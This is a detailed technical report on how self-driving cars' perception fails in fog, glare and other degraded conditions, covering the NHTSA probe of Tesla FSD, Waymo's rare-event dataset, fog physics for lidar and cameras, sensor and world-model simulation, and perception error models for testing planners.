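The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) involves takeovers, silent failures and poor record-keeping. FSD is a supervised system, so a crash in glare or fog usually means that the software failed and the driver did not correct it in time. NHTSA's list of nine crashes excludes every failure that a driver corrected in time.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this system is defective. It did not warn drivers in time in the crashes the agency reviewed, so an engineer searching those drives' logs for visibility warnings would have found little early sign of trouble.

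Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, which NHTSA summarises, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That doesn't mean it would have prevented them, and the analysis gives no reason to expect a benefit in the other six. NHTSA has concerns about both the original detector and the updated version.

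The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have caused under-reporting during parts of the period. A search could miss a crash because nobody had labelled the recording as foggy, or because the record did not show that FSD was on. NHTSA lists the manufacturer as the source for two of the nine crashes, and mandatory crash reports or the media for the other seven. It lists no consumer complaints for the case.

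NHTSA tried to close some of these gaps in its July 2026 letter to Tesla. It counted a crash if FSD was on at any point in the preceding 15 seconds, which includes cases where the driver took over too late. It also asked which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data Tesla used to train and test two versions of the detector. NHTSA also asked how often each version missed poor visibility, which Tesla can answer only if a person or other software has judged the visibility in the recordings independently of the detector.

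The letter requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, but not for each visibility condition. Even with a complete list of crashes, investigators could not calculate a crash rate for glare or fog without knowing how often the cars drove in those conditions.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million cars. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers to the letter were due on 12 August. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a recall or closure.

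### Which failures a trigger can catch

Self-driving cars record far more data than they can easily send over a mobile network, so developers often program them to save short clips around particular events, such as hard braking or a takeover. The rule for saving a clip is called a trigger. A good set of triggers can find a rare event in millions of miles of driving, as long as the event changes something the car measures.

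| Event | What the car measures | Can a trigger catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits a vehicle it never detected | A sudden jolt | Yes |
| The car detects a stopped vehicle late and brakes hard | Strong deceleration | Yes |
| The camera misses a pedestrian that the lidar detects | A disagreement between sensors | Yes, if the software compares them |
| A human brakes for a vehicle that the software, running in the background, has missed | A difference between the human's braking and the software's plan | Yes, but people also brake for many other reasons |
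| Position drifts in a tunnel | A jump when the satellite signal returns | Often, but only after the tunnel |
| Every sensor misses a vehicle in fog and the car passes it safely | Nothing unusual | No |
| The car follows a slightly wrong position along an empty road | Nothing unusual | No |

Developers can avoid part of this problem with triggers that don't depend on perception. For example, software can calculate the sun's direction from the date, time and location, and save a clip whenever the car is heading towards a low sun. People can then check those clips for missed vehicles, including ones the car passed without incident. This works well for glare because engineers already know it is dangerous, but it doesn't help with a cause nobody has thought of.

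For failures with unknown causes, the remaining option is to save clips at random and have people check them. Random clips give an unbiased estimate of how often silent failures occur, if the people checking can see what the car missed. But these failures are rare, so random clips seldom contain them. If one clip in 100,000 contains a serious miss, a team that checks 10,000 clips has only about a 10% chance of finding one.

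Triggers also skew the data they produce. A training set of thousands of hard-braking clips will have many examples of vehicles that the car detected late, but few of vehicles it never detected. The clips are useful for fixing the failures they contain, but they don't show how often each kind of failure happens on the road.

### How Waymo searched for rare events

Public datasets go through further rounds of selection. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built WOD-E2E, a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments, because most existing datasets consist largely of ordinary driving. Each original segment lasts 20 seconds. The release includes video from eight cameras, a route instruction such as "go left", and the car's motion.

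The researchers started with rules for categories such as construction zones, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. They applied these rules to software-generated labels describing the objects in each recording, where they moved and how they related to the map. For one category, they used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects. Human reviewers then discarded about 70% of the results.

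To check how selective the method was, Xu and colleagues applied it to a recent set of logs.

| Stage | Miles | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| All driving in the test | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automated search | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| After human review | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

This is why the paper describes the events as occurring with a frequency below 0.03%. The figure covers only the driving that the search found. Human review shows how many of the selected miles were false alarms. Finding out how many rare events the rules missed would require reviewing some of the other 6.38 million miles, which the paper does not describe. If the rules found only half of the relevant driving, the true share would be about 0.06%.

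The events are also far more common than the failures in the previous section. A share of 0.03% is about one mile in 3,000, whereas human drivers are involved in about one death per 90 million miles. Most of the segments show a difficult situation, such as an animal on the road, rather than a failure by the car. They are useful for testing how software handles unusual scenes, but they don't show how often perception or localisation fails.

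None of the 11 categories covers sensor faults or localisation errors. Bad weather appears in the rules for the pedestrian category, which include people crossing in low visibility, and at least one segment was recorded in snow. The published breakdown covers cities, road types, driving manoeuvres and categories of event, but not the shares of segments recorded in fog, in snow or at night. Because the segments were deliberately selected to be unusual, those shares would not represent Waymo's driving as a whole.

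The labelling may also favour events that the car noticed. Labellers had to choose the moment when the problem became visible in the camera images, and were told to pick a frame in which the car had already begun to respond. A vehicle hidden by glare may not be visible in the images, and a car that never detected it would not respond. Outside researchers can't check such a case against lidar, because the release includes no lidar data.

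### What larger fleets can find

The size of modern fleets is the best reason not to be too pessimistic about logs. Tesla has posted that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That is about 75 billion miles a year, so an event that occurs once every 100 million miles would occur about 750 times. With the right trigger, Tesla could collect hundreds of examples of an event that a small test fleet would probably never see.

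The conclusion in Tesla's post doesn't follow from the mileage, which covers the whole fleet, including cars that people were driving themselves. After a car meets a situation, Tesla still has to record it, label it correctly and train software to handle it. The visibility investigation concerns these later steps. Glare and fog are common enough for Tesla's cars to have met them many times, but the detector failed to give timely warnings.

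Waymo's recent trouble on freeways is a better example of what real driving can reveal. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 in which the company's cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem. A few days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, and Waymo recalled more than 4,400 vehicles. California's regulators described the fault as partly one of recognition. Real driving exposed the problem within weeks, and the inadequacy of the first fix within days, because the failure was fairly frequent and other people could easily see a car on the wrong side of a line of cones, whatever its own software had recorded.

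Growth also exposes new failures. The Star describes Waymo's cars meeting situations they are not prepared for as the company expands across 15 US cities, while Waymo says the rate of such cases is falling. Both can be true, because if the rate per mile halves while the fleet drives four times as far, the number of cases still doubles. Waymo then has twice as many examples to learn from, but only from the places and conditions in which it still drives. It has suspended driverless freeway rides, so until they resume, its logs will contain no new examples of how its cars handle closed freeway lanes without a driver.

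## Simulating degraded camera and lidar data

Developers who have too few recordings of fog, glare or dirty lenses can make artificial ones. There are three main methods, and some projects combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Altering recorded data | A real image or lidar scan, a type of fault and a severity | The same image or scan with the fault added |
| Rendering | A 3D scene, the weather and a model of each sensor | Images and lidar scans, with the true position of every object |
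| Generating with a learned model | Recent frames, a layout of the road and traffic, the car's motion and often a text prompt | New video frames, and sometimes lidar scans |

All three can produce data that look convincing to a person, but it is harder to establish whether the data cause the same detector errors as real bad weather. Fog is a good test because its effect on lidar follows a simple formula.

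### What fog does to a lidar pulse

Fog droplets scatter light out of a laser beam. The strength of this loss per metre is the extinction coefficient, α. A lidar pulse passes through the fog twice, once on the way to a target at distance R and once on the way back. The share of the clear-air signal that survives is therefore

exp(−2αR)

The value of α comes from the visibility, V, which is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 2%. That means exp(−αV) = 0.02, so α ≈ 3.9/V. At a visibility of 50 metres, α is 0.078 per metre, and a target 40 metres away returns

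exp(−2 × 0.078 × 40) ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2% of its clear-air signal. Some weather records define visibility by a contrast of 5% instead, which makes α about 3.0/V and the answer 0.8%. A simulator has to use the same definition as the records behind it.

Whether the lidar still detects the target depends on how far the signal in clear air exceeds the minimum the lidar needs. Suppose the lidar can detect a dark car up to 200 metres away in clear air. The signal from a surface wider than the beam falls with the square of the distance, so at 40 metres it is 25 times the minimum. The fog weakens it about 500-fold, to a twentieth of the minimum, so the lidar misses the car. The lidar would first detect it at about 26 metres, too late for the car in the earlier example, which needs 35 metres to stop from 72 km/h. A road sign that reflects 100 times as much light would still be detectable at 48 metres.

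Fog also adds false points to lidar data. Droplets near the lidar send a little of each pulse straight back, an effect known as backscatter. Because these droplets are close, their echo can be stronger than that of a car behind them. A lidar that keeps only the strongest echo then records a point in mid-air. Many lidars keep several echoes per pulse, but this helps only if the car's echo is strong enough to detect.

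Deleting lidar points at random is a poor way to simulate fog because it leaves out the long misses that cause crashes. Suppose the dark car normally returns 50 points per scan, and the software deletes 90% of all points. The car keeps five on average, scattered over its whole outline. The chance that it loses all 50 in one scan is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200, and the chance of that happening in ten scans in a row (one second for a typical lidar) is about 10⁻²³. In the real fog, the car would lose all 50 points in every scan until it was 26 metres away. Random deletion also leaves out backscatter, and it removes as large a share of points from a bright sign nearby as from a dark car in the distance.

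A better simulation calculates how much fog weakens each echo, removes the echoes too weak for the lidar to detect, and adds echoes from the fog itself. This is still an approximation because real fog is patchy and the formula assumes it is uniform.

### Altering recorded data

Altering a real recording keeps the real street, traffic and camera noise, and gives precise control over the fault. Any labels on the original still apply. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applied 12 camera faults to ten short clips of driving in Michigan, each at five levels of severity. The faults include fog, glare, motion blur, dirt or water on the lens, and heavy video compression. This produced 600 clips of 4.3 seconds, each aligned pixel by pixel with its clean original. Severity runs from 0.08, which is barely perceptible, to 0.75, which hides much of the scene. Aher also published the settings for every clip, such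 as rain density, so that other teams can reproduce it exactly.

DRIVE-C has no boxes around vehicles or pedestrians, so a team that wants to count missed vehicles has to label the vehicles first. Each clip has a sensor health score, but Aher calculates it from the type and severity of the fault, so it falls as severity rises whether or not a detector would do worse. Aher also tested a neural network that estimates the score from the video alone. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the calculated scores (0.34) and barely changed as sensor noise, compression or defocus became worse. A car that relied on such a network might not detect that its camera was badly out of focus.

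Adding realistic fog to an image takes more than a layer of grey. Fog dims the light from an object and replaces it with scattered daylight, and both effects grow with distance. The correct value for each pixel is

original × exp(−αd) + fog colour × (1 − exp(−αd))

where d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. A single camera does not measure d, so the software has to estimate it. If it spreads the haze evenly instead, nearby cars come out too faint and distant ones too clear.

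A simulation should use the same α for every sensor. At a visibility of 50 metres, a car 40 metres away keeps about 4% of its contrast in the camera image and 0.2% of its lidar signal. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) altered both camera images and lidar scans from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, at three severities of fog, snow, rain and other conditions. They changed the lidar scans in fairly generic ways, by removing points, stretching or deforming parts of the scan, and adding stray points, so a given level of lidar fog need not correspond to the same visibility as that level of camera fog. If the lidar fog is too mild, a test will overstate how well a car copes when its camera fails and it falls back on lidar. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* uses a rendering simulator partly because it is difficult to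 alter several sensors consistently.

Altered recordings also share the main weakness of log replay, which is that the new software cannot change the car's path. The other drivers in the clip do not slow down or turn on their lights in response to the artificial fog.

### Rendering a scene with a sensor model

A rendering simulator builds its images from a 3D model of a street, much as a video game does. It calculates the light that reaches each camera pixel and follows each lidar beam to the first surface it hits. The simulated car can take any path. Because the simulator stores the true position of every object, software can automatically detect when the car's perception system misses one.

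The results depend on how accurately the simulator models the weather and the sensors. A simulator can show thick fog in its camera images while its lidar model leaves every point in place. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe other weaknesses in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. Its images are not photorealistic, its weather effects are simplified, and its cameras produce sharp images at speeds that would blur those from a real camera.

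In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the NIST team of Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues used CARLA to find out which conditions matter most in one simple task, approaching a stop sign. They simulated the approach at 30 mph (48 km/h) and ran five object detectors on the car's camera images. They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's direction and height, with three settings for each, and combined these with four views of the sign: one clear, and three in which an ambulance or fire engine made it slightly, moderately or very hard to pick out. This gave 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenarios used a wider range of weather and added trees, bushes, graffiti and other obstacles or alterations to the sign.

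At each distance from the sign, the team calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five detectors' confidence scores. They used the standard deviation to measure sensitivity because it rises when the detectors disagree. To pass, the mean had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and then stay above 0.75. The car needs that distance to stop comfortably on a dry road.

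Fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the weather settings, and the detectors disagreed most when the two occurred together. The lowest sun in the first set was ten degrees below the horizon, and darkness therefore accounts for much of the "low sun" effect. Vassilev and colleagues describe one later run at that angle as having severe sun glare, but a real sun would already have set, so the run is weak evidence about glare on the road.

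An obstacle could reduce confidence as much as bad weather. In one clear-weather run, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The mean confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and did not pass 0.75 until the car was less than 14 metres away. In another run, with heavy rain, fog and a tree in front of the sign, the mean was 0.70 at the stopping distance. It passed 0.75 at about 20 metres, but then dropped and did not stay above 0.75 until about 8 metres. A planner that relied on those scores might start to brake and then stop braking.

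The standard deviation can mislead on its own. When all five detectors miss the sign, they agree, so the standard deviation is low in some of the most dangerous cases, as the team acknowledges. The pass mark also assumes a dry road, which makes it lenient in rain. With Vassilev and colleagues' friction value for wet asphalt, their formula gives a stopping distance of about 50 metres.

To check the simulations, Vassilev and colleagues drove a real car twice towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 mph, the mean confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was ten metres away, then recovered. At 25 mph, it was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. Both patterns resemble simulated ones, but two drives are too few to establish the team's conclusion that its simulations accurately reflect real-world perception. The team reports no bad weather in either drive, so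 the check supports the results for partly hidden signs but doesn't test those for fog or darkness.

### When damaged sensors control the car

In the NIST simulations, the car kept a constant speed whatever the detectors reported. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a closed-loop test instead. They rendered clean camera and lidar data in CARLA, then added faults before the data reached the driving software. They focused on uneven degradation, where a fault affects one sensor more than another, or only part of a sensor's view.

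The eight camera faults include mud on the lens, patches of glare, darkness and motion blur. One of the five lidar faults blocks a wedge of the view. Another imitates rain and fog by removing points according to their distance and adding false returns near the sensor. These are the two main effects that random deletion misses.

The team tested several systems on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, with the same fault present throughout each route. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The table shows the average over three runs.

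| System | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for camera and lidar | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser, an established design | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| The team's design | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

TransFuser learns how to combine camera and lidar data, but has no separate check on whether the data are damaged. The team's design estimates how reliable each part of each sensor's view is and gives less weight to the damaged parts. Simulation makes it easy to train such a system, because the software that adds a fault also records which pixels it changed, whereas a person would have to label the pixels affected by real mud on a lens.

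The new design outscored TransFuser by 8.5 to 13.7 points in all three conditions. The scores have standard deviations of five to seven points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A simpler comparison suggests that a second sensor does not always help. With the camera damaged and the lidar intact, the equal-weight system scored 14.7, while a system with only the damaged camera scored 18.4. That difference is within the variation between runs, but the clean lidar brought no clear benefit. The comparison has no runs with all sensors clean, so it can't show how much the faults lowered each system's score.

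The test is also of limited use for studying fog. Tao and colleagues chose the camera and lidar faults independently in the runs with both sensors damaged. A run might combine a dark camera image with a blocked wedge of lidar, whereas real fog degrades both sensors together and by related amounts. The lidar input extends only 32 metres ahead, so the test could not reproduce the failure to detect a dark car at 40 metres.

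The system's estimates of its own reliability barely responded to shifts in the camera's colours, and when a sensor failed completely, they no longer showed which parts of its view were usable. The team trained and tested the system on the same families of fault, although the test used new routes and some more severe faults. They caution that real faults may differ in appearance, duration and the parts of the view they affect.

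### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces the hand-built 3D scene with a neural network trained on large amounts of video. The network predicts the next frames from the previous ones and the car's motion, so a different steering command produces a different view. An engineer can type "foggy", and the network generates fog based on its training videos. Engineers therefore don't have to write an equation for fog or build a 3D model of a flooded street.

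The network learns what fog looks like, but its output is not constrained to follow the physics of a particular sensor, which makes failures hard to interpret. If a detector misses a car in generated fog, the fog may have hidden the car as real fog would, or the network may have drawn the car badly or left it out.

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates both camera images and lidar scans. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the traffic, the time of day or the weather. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded cul-de-sac, a tornado and a foggy version of an ordinary scene.

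These examples show that the model can produce many kinds of scenes for both types of sensor. Waymo also describes the output as highly realistic and says it helps prepare its cars for rare events, but it has not published measurements to support these claims. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

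The accuracy of the generated lidar data is the biggest open question. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no laser measurements, and Waymo added the lidar output in later training. If that training relied on Waymo's own recordings, it included few examples of the worst weather, because the company often pauses service when bad weather is expected. A good test would compare generated and real scans in fog of known visibility, checking whether dark cars disappear at shorter distances than bright signs and whether false points appear near the sensor.

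NVIDIA has published more evidence for its own model, though only for cameras. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates video for up to four cameras in real time. The model takes a first image, a text prompt and a map of lanes and traffic that the simulator updates as the car moves. NVIDIA has released the code and the trained model, so outsiders can test it.

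The team generated video for 1,000 clips held out of training, then ran existing vehicle and lane detectors on it. The lane detector scored 0.83 out of 1 and the vehicle detector 0.40. These scores measure how well the vehicles and lanes in the video match the map used to guide the model. The team gives no scores for the same detectors on the real clips, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the generated video rather than the detectors.

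The quality of the generated video also declines during a run. In a 20-second run, a standard measure of the statistical difference between generated and real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. NVIDIA describes runs of several minutes as stable and free of obvious visual collapse. Both can be true because video can look acceptable to a person while becoming less like what a real camera would record.

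NVIDIA claims that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy" for evaluating driving software. Basant and colleagues tested four driving systems on 501 recorded scenes, once in OmniDreams and once in NuRec, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs 3D scenes from recordings. The four systems ranked in the same order in both simulators by how often they hit something or left the road. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Three of the four systems are the same network with four, two or one cameras, and removing cameras would very likely make it worse. The test also counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path. And NuRec is itself a simulator, so agreement with it does not show that the ranking would hold on real roads.

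In a separate test, NuRec's video became much less realistic when the car strayed further from its recorded path, because NuRec had no recordings from those positions. OmniDreams' video degraded less. This matters for closed-loop testing, where a car that brakes late or swerves soon leaves the recorded path.

None of these tests measures how accurately OmniDreams reproduces fog, glare or a dirty lens. NVIDIA shows night and snow versions of a scene, which demonstrate that the model's output can be controlled for appearance. Before training, the team removed clips with unreliable sensor data or visual artefacts. This was sensible for getting clean video, but it probably also removed examples of the degradation that a safety tester would want to simulate.

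### Severity levels and failure rates

The prompt "foggy" does not specify a visibility. DRIVE-C's severity of 0.35 and CARLA's fog density of 67% are more precise, but they are settings on a scale, not quantities that a weather station measures. Engineers can still plot how often a detector fails as the setting rises, which gives a robustness curve. The curve helps them compare detectors and find the setting at which each starts to fail. It does not show how often a detector will fail on the road, because that also depends on how often the car meets each level of severity.

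Suppose an engineer tests a detector on the same number of clips at each of DRIVE-C's five fog severities. The failure rates and the fog in the two towns below are invented for illustration.

| Fog severity | Clips in which the detector fails | Share of test clips | Share of drives, inland town | Share of drives, coastal town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 0.08 | 0% | 20% | 0.6% | 5% |
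| 0.18 | 1% | 20% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.35 | 5% | 20% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 20% | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **17%** | **0.02%** | **0.4%** |

The detector and its robustness curve are the same in all three cases. The 17% figure comes only from the engineer's choice to test each severity equally often. On the road, the detector would fail in about one drive in 4,000 in the inland town and one in 240 in the coastal town. Similarly, two thirds of the first 972 scenarios in the NIST study have fog and a third take place with the sun below the horizon, so the share that a detector fails would be a poor guide to its failure rate in any real city.

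To estimate an overall failure rate, the engineer must convert the severity scale into a physical quantity such as visibility. Weather records can then show how often each visibility occurs where and when the fleet drives. The failure rate at each severity level also has to be measured accurately, which takes more clips than DRIVE-C provides. With ten clips at each level, a detector that fails about 25% of the time could still pass all ten.

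Testing conditions in combination greatly increases the number of scenarios. If the NIST team had used ten settings for each weather condition instead of three, its first set would have grown from 972 scenarios to 400,000. Vassilev and colleagues suggest sampling scenarios at random instead, or searching mainly among conditions where detectors already perform poorly.

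## Simulating perception errors without simulating sensors

In most self-driving systems, the planner works only from the list of objects that perception produces, so a simulator can leave out the sensors. The simulator takes its own true list of objects, deletes some, shifts others, and passes the result to the planner. For example, it can imitate a vehicle missed in low sun by deleting that vehicle from the list for one second, without simulating the glare.

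A perception error model determines which errors to add. It is a probability distribution,

p(perceived state | true state)

which gives the chance of each list that perception might produce from a given arrangement of road users. The simulator draws a new list at every step. If the car brakes late because of one error, it is closer to the vehicle ahead at the next step, and the model draws the next error for that shorter distance. The simulation is therefore closed-loop, at a fraction of the cost of rendering images.

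Innes and Ramamoorthy used such a model to study rare failures of automatic braking. They argue that photorealism is unnecessary if the planner's input contains the same errors as in a real car. Most of the difficulty is in reproducing those errors. The method also doesn't suit cars driven by a single neural network, because the network may not produce an object list to alter.

### Fitting a model to recordings

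In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 labelled driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They replayed the sensor data through Apollo's perception software, so for each labelled moment they had both the objects that were really there and the objects that Apollo reported.

They then matched the two lists, pairing only objects less than 10 metres apart. This limit affects the model. If Apollo places a car eight metres too far away, the result counts as a detection with a large position error under a 10-metre limit, but as a miss under a five-metre limit.

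The next step is to choose the variables that explain the errors. Piazzoni and colleagues divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, then split each cell into four levels according to how much of an object was hidden behind other things. This gives 480 combinations out to 100 metres.

For each combination, they fitted a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. The states are "detected" and "missed", and the probabilities come from counting. For example,

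P(missed next | missed now) = miss-to-miss transitions / all transitions from a miss

The model represents persistence through the chance that a miss continues into the next frame. Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten given consecutive frames is 10⁻¹⁰. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the overall miss rate can still be 10%, but the chance of missing the vehicle in all ten frames is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%.

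When the model detects an object, it draws a position error from a two-variable normal distribution. The variables are the ratio of perceived to true distance and the error in direction. Each combination needs seven parameters, two for the chain and five for the position errors, so 480 combinations need 3,360. Many combinations have few examples, so Piazzoni and colleagues pulled each estimate towards those of neighbouring combinations, more strongly where data were scarce. A combination with no data gets the average of its neighbours' estimates.

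The model alters only real objects, so it never produces a ghost. It draws a new position error at each step, so position errors don't persist as misses do, apart from a fixed average offset in each cell. The nuScenes labels are also half a second apart, which is too far apart to show a miss that begins and ends between them.

### Why detection scores failed to predict near-collisions

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted three versions of the model, using data from the front camera alone, from lidar alone, and from camera, lidar and radar together. They ran each version 500 times in three simulated scenarios with Apollo driving. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of a pedestrian or vehicle, which they considered as severe as a collision.

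| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slower vehicle is ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera's detection rate would not have predicted this, because straight ahead it fell more slowly with distance than the rates of the other two setups. The camera-only car also detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but its position errors were so large that Apollo did not recognise that it was about to hit the pedestrian.

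Standard scores do measure position error, usually as the overlap between an object's detected and true outlines. But they average over many objects and moments, most of which don't affect the car's path. They also leave out the effect of the planner. For example, the camera-only car did better with both hazards present than with the pedestrian alone, because the slower vehicle made Apollo drive more cautiously.

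A zero in the table means 500 runs without a failure, which by the 3/n rule is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% per run. Piazzoni and colleagues say that a model is valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with its real perception system, and that properly validating a model fitted to real data would require physical tests. Without those tests, the experiment is better evidence about how perception errors affect Apollo than about how often any of these cars would crash.

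More flexible models can reproduce a wider range of errors. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) used a transformer, a type of neural network. They report that it imitates modern detectors more faithfully than earlier error models do. By searching its output for errors that would cause problems for a planner, they raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%.

### Injecting one type of error at a time

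An engineer can also choose the errors directly, without fitting a model. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) tested six types of error, which they call hallucinations. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, through gaps between five cars that had right of way. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them.

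| Error | What the planner receives | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One of the crossing cars is absent | 5.2 |
| Blind region | All cars in a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide are absent | 4.9 |
| Angular drift | Every car appears 5 to 25 degrees to one side | 2.5 |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Latency | Information that is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 |
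| Linear drift | Every car appears too near the junction or too far from it | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

A little over 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision, so a fivefold increase in the odds of a collision raises the rate to roughly 6%. The ranking depends heavily on the junction, where all the traffic came from the left. An angular drift of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while drifts to the left had no significant effect.

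The researchers injected errors at rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The two lowest rates had no significant effect on collisions, while a rate of 50% multiplied the odds of a collision by 8.5. The rate applied differently to intermittent and permanent errors. For intermittent errors, the software drew at random every 14.5 milliseconds whether to inject an error, so a 1% rate produced one about every 1.5 seconds. For permanent errors, it drew once at the start of the run, so a 1% rate left 99 runs in 100 with no error. Permanent errors still had the larger effect, multiplying the odds of a collision by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for intermittent errors.

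The paper's distance results are harder to accept. The closest approach to another car averaged 8.62 metres in runs without injection and 1.73 metres less in runs assigned a permanent error. But averaged over the five rates, only about 18% of the runs assigned an error should have contained one. For those runs alone to account for the difference, their closest approach would have had to shrink by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the full 8.62 metres. Either the software applied errors more often than the paper describes, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. It is therefore safer to compare types of error with each other than with the runs without injection.

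### Small errors that cause crashes

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for the smallest perception errors that would make a planner break a driving rule, in this case by causing a collision. They first fitted an error model to a modern camera-and-lidar detector and tuned their driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random runs of each scenario. Then they searched for failures in three steps:

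1. Delete each vehicle in turn to find one whose absence causes a collision.
2. Shorten the deletion until it is only just long enough to cause the collision.
3. Restore some of the missing detections, with small errors in position and heading. Keep a change only if it improves the perception score and the car still crashes.

In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the search found a collision with one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of six centimetres. Perception scored 0.98 out of 1 on the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure. Most of the failures the search found scored higher than 99% of the real detector's results on nuScenes. Adding a penalty for long gaps in detection did not solve the problem, because the search replaced missed detections with small, well-timed position errors.

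These failures may be very rare, because small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash. The fitted model assigned the error sequences a higher likelihood than at least 95% of real ones, but this is weaker evidence against rarity than it seems, because a sequence can get a high likelihood simply by containing few errors. Suppose a detector independently misses 5% of frames. Over 100 frames, a sequence with no misses is about 2.5 million times likelier than any particular sequence with five. Yet five misses are far more common than none, because there are 75 million ways to arrange them.

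Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total probability of such failures. Their 100 collision-free runs don't establish it either, since they are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3% in each scenario.

### Large errors that do no harm

Many obvious perception failures are harmless. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) designed 100 scenarios in the driving simulator NuPlan, each with a deliberate failure. The failures were 35 missing obstacles, 30 ghost obstacles, 30 errors in properties such as speed or the colour of a traffic light, and five errors in the car's own position. Only 24 scenarios ended in a collision.

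A car that made an emergency stop after every perception failure would therefore stop far too often. The researchers developed a monitor that compares the scene the car perceives with a plausible alternative, such as the same scene with the missing vehicle restored. It predicts many possible futures for both scenes and gives each a danger score. It then estimates the relative scenario risk,

P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

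where A is the danger score in the perceived scene, B is the score in the alternative, and θ is a threshold that most of the perceived futures stay below. A high value means that the car's plan looks safe only because of the perception error.

With its best settings, the monitor caught 22 of the 24 collisions and raised five false alarms. The first alarm came 4.72 seconds before the collision on average, though the median was only about three seconds. Its F1 score, which combines missed collisions and false alarms, was 0.86 out of 1. Two existing methods scored about 0.4, hardly better than the 0.39 a monitor would get by raising an alarm in every scenario.

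However, the test gave the monitor a large advantage. The researchers made the alternative scene by adding small random errors to the true one, so the monitor had nearly correct information about what perception had got wrong. In a silent failure, nothing would prompt the car to consider an alternative scene.

### Choosing when to inject a fault

Random fault injection mostly hits moments when nothing is at stake. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a method called Bayesian fault injection to find the dangerous moments first. It uses a safety margin,

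δ = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

and looks for faults that turn a positive margin into a zero or negative one.

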